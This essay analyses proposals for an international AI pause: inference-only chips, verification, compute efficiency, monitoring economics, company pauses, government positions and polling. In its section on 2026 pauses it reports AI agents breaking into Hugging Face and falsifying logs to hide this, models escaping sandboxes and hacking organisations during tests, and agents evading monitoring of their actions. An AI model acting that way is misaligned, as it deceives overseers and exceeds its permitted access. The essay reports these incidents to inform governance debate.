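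The treaty might also come too late for training limits to work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if developers have already trained dangerous models, authorities would have to restrict inference (running a finished model). That is much harder than restricting training, because a finished model can run on a few chips.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a pause that would rely less on inspectors and more on the chips themselves. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the plan in a Project Syndicate article, published in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They call it a "hardwired pause" and think it could last ten years or more.

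The United States and China, with other countries if possible, would first stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would register the existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. As these became plentiful, the countries would retire the old chips.

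Such chips are possible because training a model involves work that running it does not. To answer a question, a chip passes data forward through the model's stored numbers. To train the model, it must also work backwards to calculate how each number should change, keep many intermediate results in memory, write the new numbers and share them with thousands of other chips. A designer can restrict these extra operations. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who also co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

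The most restrictive design builds one approved model into the circuit, so the chip can never run another. The company Taalas has already done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites the company's figure of up to 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Few customers want a chip that can run only one model when better models appear every few months. A pause would remove that drawback and so create demand for the chips the plan requires.

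This approach offers industry more than a simple ban on chips would. Data centres could keep growing and selling AI services. Eichengreen and colleagues would also let scientists use training chips for declared work in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

However, the old chips would still be in place for the first years, and inspectors would have to tell training from inference on them. Fithian concedes that the tools for this will take time to become reliable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says that its author knows of no demonstration that reaches the strength needed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that the world does not yet have such tools and asked the US government to help develop them. Barnett notes that in the meantime governments could take the cruder step of switching the chips off and letting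 a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power, but then nobody could use them for inference either.

Like MIRI's plan, this one also requires an accurate count of existing chips. A country that hid 1 percent of ten million chips would have 100,000 that were not counted.

### How a halt would weaken

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that the compute needed falls by roughly a factor of three each year. If chip requirements fell at that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 after five years (100,000/3⁵).

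Barnett reports estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. The table also includes a value of 10 and a slower case in which a research ban doubles the time each improvement takes, so the requirement falls threefold every two years. It assumes the same type of chip and length of training run throughout.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
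|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 58,000 | 19,000 | 6,400 | 16 |
| 3 times | 33,000 | 3,700 | 410 | 8 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 2.1 |

Once a project needs only 16 chips, it fits within MIRI's limit for unmonitored equipment. Inspectors would lose most of their advantage well before then, because a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building.

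The estimates differ mainly because researchers measure different things. The lower ones tend to measure how efficiently models learn to predict text. The higher ones measure how efficiently a developer can match a capability that another developer has already reached, so they also include gains from better data and from training on a stronger model's answers. During a halt there would be no new frontier model to learn from, so the higher estimates probably exaggerate how fast a developer violating the halt could get beyond today's models, which is what a halt is meant to prevent. They may be about right for copying today's models, but a halt would leave many of those in use anyway.

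Nobody knows how much a ban on research would slow the fall, because no country has tried one. If most improvements depend on large experiments, a limit on training would slow them even without a separate ban. If a few people can find them with a few dozen chips, a ban would slow progress only to the extent that it discouraged those people and kept them from publishing. Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. He sees an advantage in how few people can advance the frontier, since a government would have trouble recruiting many of them into a secret project without anyone noticing.

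*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce such a ban. They could check what declared chips are doing, review developers' training data, or have software scan what people ask AI models to do and flag forbidden research. None of this works on chips inspectors don't know about. Running an AI research assistant takes far fewer chips than training a model, so scanning gives strong assurance only if inspectors cover nearly every cluster that could run such an assistant. If AI models learn to do AI research unaided, watching human scientists will not be enough.

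Developers can also improve results without new training by letting a model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* describes this as the main way frontier systems now gain capability. A halt on training would not prevent this, though Barnett notes that reaching dangerous levels of capability this way might take so much compute that only large, monitored sites could do it.

### Response time during a pause

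The parties to an agreement need enough time to react when they discover a violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how that time changes during a pause. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower's speed is the sum of two parts:

speed = own research + 0.106 × gap

The second part represents copying, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap in capability each month. Copying provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it adds less as the gap narrows, so the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

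Suppose that both countries stop but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. After a two-year pause, the follower would have 16 times the compute, and its own research would run four times as fast if it restarted in secret. It would then close the same gap in 5.7 months instead of 12. The time falls by less than a factor of four because extra chips do not speed up copying.

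The pause benefits each country by lowering both the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. Each could also gain by cheating, so both have to pay for monitoring, and they need more of it as the response time shrinks. The agreement holds while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive when the response time drops below 6.9 months, about a year and a half into the pause.

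| Assumption | Pause can last until |
|---|---|
| Basic example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement is possible |

The closer a follower's compute is to the leader's, the sooner it would catch up. With equal compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

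The precise dates deserve little weight because Gan calls the figures illustrative and takes several of them from the AI Futures Project's guesses. He also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to react if the leader cheated. If that time shrank too, the agreement would fail sooner. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, about twice its present lag, if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely. This supports Gan's view that copying is important, but it may matter less than the 81 percent in his example implies.

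Gan's deadline exists because the number of chips keeps growing, and the hardwired pause would stop that growth for training chips. But efficiency gains have much the same effect as extra chips. If the number of chips stayed constant and efficiency tripled every year, the basic deadline in Gan's equations would move only from month 19 to about month 25. A ten-year halt would therefore also require slower research, rapid retirement of old chips, or much cheaper monitoring.

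Supporters of a halt want it to last for years. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. One of the group's plans includes a five-year pause, which Gan says must pass his test.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Nuclear negotiators have written agreements around breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the agreement. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two thirds and limited its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to a year. International inspectors monitored the plants, so other governments would have had most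 of that year to respond.

A LessWrong post, *AI breakout time*, proposes designing an AI pause in the same way. It mainly argues that each model helps developers build the next one, so the last stretch before dangerous capability will be faster than earlier ones. A pause that starts at a higher level of capability therefore leaves less time to catch someone cheating.

In Gan's model, a developer working at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the model's capability scale, which runs from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists. The second half takes about three months. If countries paused at the halfway point, a leader that immediately broke the agreement could therefore finish between two inspections if inspectors visited only twice a year.

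The Iran deal also shows how politics can undo an agreement. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits, but President Trump withdrew in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed them. Because the deal was not a treaty, he did not need the Senate's consent. A treaty might last longer, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter for that reason in an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He expects an AI disaster to push the American and Chinese leaders into a direct deal instead, but warns that the technology to verify one is not ready.

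### How governments could lose the option to stop

Waiting for a disaster assumes that governments will still be able to act afterwards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop them from acting and judges how easily each could be reversed.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued efficiency gains; new methods that need less compute; a dangerous model in existence, released to the public, or operating autonomously outside human control |
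| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; a society that depends on AI; geopolitical change |
| Possible | Owners defeating the monitoring; company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

A dangerous model is hard to undo because its owner cannot prove that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. *We need a hardware moratorium now* adds that thieves can copy a secret model, and nobody can then recall it. After such a theft, governments would have to watch even small computers that could run the model.

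Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips if they expected a ban, which could make a halt harder to enforce. Barnett also warns that some would refuse to let rivals inspect chips in military data centres.

The table reflects Barnett's judgement rather than measurements, and MIRI wants a halt. But some people who are unsure about a halt also support some of the preparations. Fist, Khan and colleagues do not know whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they call for the US government to speed up work on verification. Governments could use it to check narrower promises even if they never need it for a halt.

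### Chips and uranium

Critics often object that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Instruments can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips emit nothing distinctive. Companies everywhere also want chips, while few businesses need uranium.

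In other respects chips are easier to control than uranium, because they have to be manufactured, whereas many countries have uranium in the ground. Fithian adds that companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities because they can deduct its cost, so most purchases leave a long paper trail.

The most serious difference is that physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs, and that amount hardly changes, so inspectors in Iran could use the same figure every year. The number of chips a dangerous training run needs will keep falling, so an AI agreement has to tighten its limits repeatedly, and each change gives someone a chance to object.

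Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that people will find a way around any single control, so it recommends layers, such as compute limits together with controls on who can use powerful models and for what. A cheat might get past one check, but would have much more trouble getting past all of them for months without a leak. The case for layers is convincing for a project with 100,000 chips, but less so for one with a few hundred.

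### Surveillance

The stricter versions of a halt would be intrusive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies and read their messages, code and work logs. This would let them enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI that does AI research unaided, but it would also expose some of the world's most valuable trade secrets to foreign officials. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman finding that arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. His own model includes only the money spent on monitoring, so it may make agreements look too easy.

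Scanning what people ask AI models would affect far more people. A government with access to everyone's questions could look for dissidents as easily as for forbidden research.

Supporters reply that a halt does not have to begin with any of this. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would not affect home computers or most small businesses, and inspectors can learn a lot from what a data centre's chips are doing without reading anyone's conversations. Inference-only chips would need even less monitoring. The reply is strongest while dangerous training needs thousands of chips and existing models cannot do AI research by themselves. If either changes, governments may have to choose between much more surveillance and giving up the halt. That is a reason to start early if they are going to halt development.

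### A pause that never ends

A pause could also become permanent. MIRI's agreement would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and it is unclear who would have to be persuaded, and by what evidence. Officials might prefer to keep their powers, and so might companies. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the owners of today's best models could become "privileged monopolists" with no new competitors. Whoever approves which models can run on the chips would also hold a great deal of power.

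Negotiators could have the halt expire unless members voted to renew it, and governments could regulate prices. The hardwired pause is planned to last about ten years, but its inference-only chips would make it slow to reverse, because factories would need time to start making training chips again after a decade without new ones. That delay is useful against cheating, but it would be a drawback if researchers solved the safety problem in year three.

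A halt is more likely to end too early, because of efficiency gains or elections, than to last forever because officials keep it in place. A permanent halt would require many governments to keep renewing the limits and paying for inspections while the temptation to leave grew. The risk of a permanent halt is greater if it concentrates power in one body that members cannot leave.

### Threats of force

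MIRI's draft allows the coalition to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions fail. Supporters of a halt have also proposed military force as a last resort, but critics fear such a threat could start the kind of war a halt is supposed to prevent. Inspectors could mistake an innocent data centre for a forbidden project, or a government could use the agreement as a pretext for attacking an enemy.

The threat of attack is most plausible against a small state trying to build superintelligence against the wishes of both superpowers. Even then, the coalition could cut off chips, spare parts and money long before it considered attacking. A threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre is less plausible because both countries have nuclear weapons.

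The two superpowers could rely on the milder threat of restarting development if the other broke the halt, which is how a country responds to a secret project in Gan's model. But a government that believed the race would probably kill everyone might hesitate to resume it, and its rival might count on that hesitation.

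## What companies and governments have done when asked to slow down

No government has yet had to verify a halt, but several people have asked AI companies and governments to slow down. The responses are evidence about whether companies and governments would ever agree to a halt.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's dropped pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign. No major developer paused. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in July Musk launched his own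 AI company, xAI.

Competition was only one reason for refusing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the faults that safety researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the harm AI does now, objected that the signatories were preoccupied with hypothetical future threats. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause, but nobody had the means to verify one and no government ordered it. The episode is good evidence that companies will ignore a voluntary request, but it did not test an agreement with inspectors and penalties.

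Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is more troubling for supporters of a halt, because the company went back on its own promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The February version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A company that takes the danger seriously had accepted the argument against stopping alone. Its rivals also learned that a company can cancel such a promise whenever it likes.

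### The pauses of 2026

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
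|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Followed the discovery that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
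| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Its own researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident. It wanted better security and alignment |

A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment meant to contain a model while it works. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend.

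The company did not stop all its work in any of these cases. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, but the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. During the later, broader pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI restarted training after fixing them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but the company itself decided what counted as fixed. In a separate review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production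 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from these pauses. OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but a rough calculation suggests the loss was small. Frontier models have been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a company that lost 11 full days of progress would fall 0.4 points behind, and one that lost six weeks would fall 1.6 behind. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. Since companies release models at irregular intervals, outsiders could hardly detect losses of this size.

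*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland disagrees. His group's model predicts that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay could still be worthwhile, since Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. A commenter on the post adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

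These pauses disprove the strongest version of the argument from rivalry, that competition makes any restraint impossible. Two companies competing for first place stopped valuable work, and one of them stopped without an accident forcing it to. But both were at the front of the field, the pauses were short, and no rival had to do anything in return. Anthropic's conduct also fits its February policy, under which it slows down when its competitive position allows. Nobody has yet seen what either company would do if stopping meant losing its place.

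### Proposals to slow everyone

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to *biosecurity state capacity*, a blog post by a researcher at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. No single company could provide that capacity. Like Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch", it would let governments slow down without committing them to do so.

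Amodei went further in September. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

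1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

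He thought one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, but he stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him the same day, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia would be among the first to lose sales if its customers trained less.

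AI Impacts asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI is extremely dangerous, don't agree to pause together. One reason is that competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break competition law. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. The four also have investors, and they do not control Meta or the Chinese developers. AI Impacts replies that such influential people could surely win over the others they need, including China's leader. Their public agreement in September was a partial test of that claim, and it produced promises about evaluators but no joint limit on training.

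Companies have found even the promise about evaluators hard to keep in full. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that they are letting evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, not showing them everything an employee would see. Chinese inspectors would presumably get less access.

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published further proposals within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if everyone observed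 it from January 2027.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead want the companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that decisions would rest with the law in Amodei's and with the companies in OpenAI's. OpenAI does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

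OpenAI complains that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Players in an assurance game face the same problem. The company has promised to publish its own perplexity figures, from which rivals could learn something about its progress, although outsiders cannot yet verify them.

### Amodei on whether AI can be stopped

Amodei's views matter because he runs one of the leading companies and has changed his mind in public. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it much, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies held back. A reviewer, in *on the adolescence of technology*, wondered how he could ever find the evidence that would make China stop. That same month Amodei also said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, so at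 that point he seemed to regard a mutual halt as desirable but out of reach.

Anthropic's *2028 ai leadership* then argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage over China. But Anthropic also concluded that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *why anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of ai* calls such an agreement an extremely complex form of arms control and doubts that the race can slow down.

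By September Amodei had reversed his position on slowing, but in November he still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first concerns feasibility. The other two would apply equally to a pause that China joined, so they are hard to reconcile with his remark in January. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

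Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. This is a promise to stop even if others continue, made nine months after the company withdrew a similar one. He does not explain how Anthropic would find out that it had been wrong to think safe AI was possible.

He proposes slowing down only if this does not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. He also hopes to coordinate with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

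*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, finds this contradictory because some of Amodei's preparations for a China that refuses to cooperate give China more reason to refuse. It draws on the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is further behind is harder to persuade to pause. Export controls that widen the gap could therefore make the last of Amodei's steps harder. They would still help with the second, since American companies can slow down for longer if China is further behind.

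The same article criticises his proposed speed limit on self-improving AI, which was modelled on the missile agreements of the 1970s. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see how fast a system is improving its successor. The waiting period he proposed in November should be easier to check, since an evaluator inside a company can ask what a new model is doing. It would bind China only if someone could also ask this inside Chinese companies.

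### The suspicion of self-interest

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, and costly safety rules tend to burden new companies more than established ones. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

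Altman and Musk supported a slowdown even though it would keep their companies behind Anthropic, which suggests that protecting a lead is not the whole explanation. However, nothing yet bound them to act on that support. Anthropic's own delay in November is harder to explain as an attempt to hold others back, because it slowed only Anthropic. But the company had completed its share sale eleven days before it announced the delay, so it was not short of money. The sale raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

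Companies have also profited from urging Washington to race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology executives had promoted the idea of a race for years because it served their interests. By November 2026 Wang was at Meta and urging his peers to question whether superintelligence was inevitable. Executives can gain from making Washington afraid of either China or AI, but those motives are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

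Companies' self-interest is a good reason not to leave the matter to them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering with Boeing. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The article concludes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Amodei largely agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

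### The American government

The New Indian Express reports that within three days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His main reason for refusing to slow down was competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter."

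These are reasons for the United States not to stop alone, but they don't explain why it should refuse a slowdown that China also observed, which was Amodei's third step. They do make a joint slowdown harder to reach. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger prize makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, and a president who believes that the winner takes everything has assumed the size of prize least favourable to an agreement.

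Some writers dispute that belief. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks people often assert the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. In Bauschard's view, they seldom say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. *America First*, a newsletter post, questions whether China would overtake the United States at all, and asks whether the United States could pace AI progress by itself.

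The US government has shown it can act quickly. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. These measures limited who could use finished models, which is much less than halting training. Even so, two of the most valuable companies in the world had to comply, and most frontier work happens in the US. If the government decided to stop American training runs, company resistance would probably not be the main obstacle.

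The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it includes steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord may get companies used to outside scrutiny, which a later agreement would need, but it does not require anyone to train more slowly.

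Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would halt the construction of new AI data centres in the United States. The halt would be easy to enforce, because a building site is hard to hide, and it would slow the growth of American computing power. But companies could still train new models in their existing data centres and build new ones abroad. The bill also cannot stop construction in China, so it would be unilateral restraint unless China followed.

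### China and the US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the US and China announced talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about accidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side, and they are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November 2026". Both statements say the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions slowing down.

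The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, had hoped for more from the September talks. It had urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the pace of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be foolish not to find out whether progress was possible.

China's foreign ministry responded politely to Trump's new vocabulary, saying that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could deepen their discussions as the technology developed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The state-run newspaper Global Times was much harsher about Amodei's essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from AI governance.

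That complaint is about Amodei's condition on China, with its chip controls, more than the idea that everyone should slow down, so it does not amount to a refusal of mutual restraint. A newspaper editorial is also weaker evidence than a government's own decision, and none of these statements includes an offer to slow Chinese development. Chinese scholars have at least followed the debate. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai says that Anthropic publicly called for a global pause and that the public and the industry responded less warmly than the company had expected.

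In November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the AI dialogue between the two countries had been established. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the speech but mentions no meeting between the delegations, so it is unclear whether they met that month as planned.

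The experts VOA interviewed expect modest results. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests sharing cases of real physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

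A channel for governments to report AI accidents to each other could supply some of the shared evidence of danger that a mutual halt would require, though it would not itself slow development. A government that reports an accident at one of its own companies is admitting a weakness, so its rival has less reason to dismiss the report than a general warning about AI.

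## What the public and experts say about a halt

President Trump rejects a slowdown, but most Americans tell pollsters they want one. The share depends heavily on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describe two of the five in more detail.

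| Pollster | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving "too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
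| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
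| The Economist and YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

CBS News and Quinnipiac polled Americans about a week apart, yet the shares who favored stopping or slowing AI development differ by 22 points. Sampling error would explain only about four of those points. Quinnipiac told people that a stop would last until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which makes stopping sound like a sensible precaution. CBS News just listed four speeds of development. The pollsters may also have reached different kinds of people, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

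Fox News asked about the use of AI, so someone who thinks schools and employers are adopting chatbots too quickly could say yes without having a view on whether companies should train new models.

### Support for a pause or a ban

Far more people support a halt when pollsters describe it as temporary. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Verasight asked about a proposal from "some experts" to temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Of the respondents, 67 percent supported the pause, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were unsure. The question did not mention the drawbacks of a pause or the experts who oppose one.

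The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, got a similar result from a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. However, respondents judged each policy separately, so they could support policies that contradict one another. Among people who work in AI, for example, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

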